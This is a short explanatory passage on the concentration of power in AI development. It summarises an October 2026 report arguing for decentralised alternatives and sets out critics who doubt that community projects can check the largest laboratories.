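Strict rules for organisers could protect the public but also entrench the companies that can best afford to comply. The Decentralization Research Center argues for preserving alternatives to concentrated AI. Its October 2026 report, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives, three case studies by builders, and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards.

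They concluded that AI's development need not end in concentration. They found working alternatives at every layer except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, and argued that most of them lie outside a safety debate that concerns a few frontier systems. That is a good reason not to impose a frontier laboratory's duties on a small model for a local language. But people who build the alternatives supplied much of the evidence, and documenting what exists doesn't show how many users would choose them over a company's product.

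Critics doubt that alternatives of this kind can do much about the power of the largest laboratories. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticizes groups that want to move authority from companies and regulators to the communities most affected by AI. A passage quoted in Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* argues that community projects will never match the leading models, and that governments must coordinate on problems such as the security of frontier weights. According to the passage, a wide range of independent institutions that use AI offers more hope, because a laboratory that has to satisfy all of them can't get its way by capturing a single regulator.
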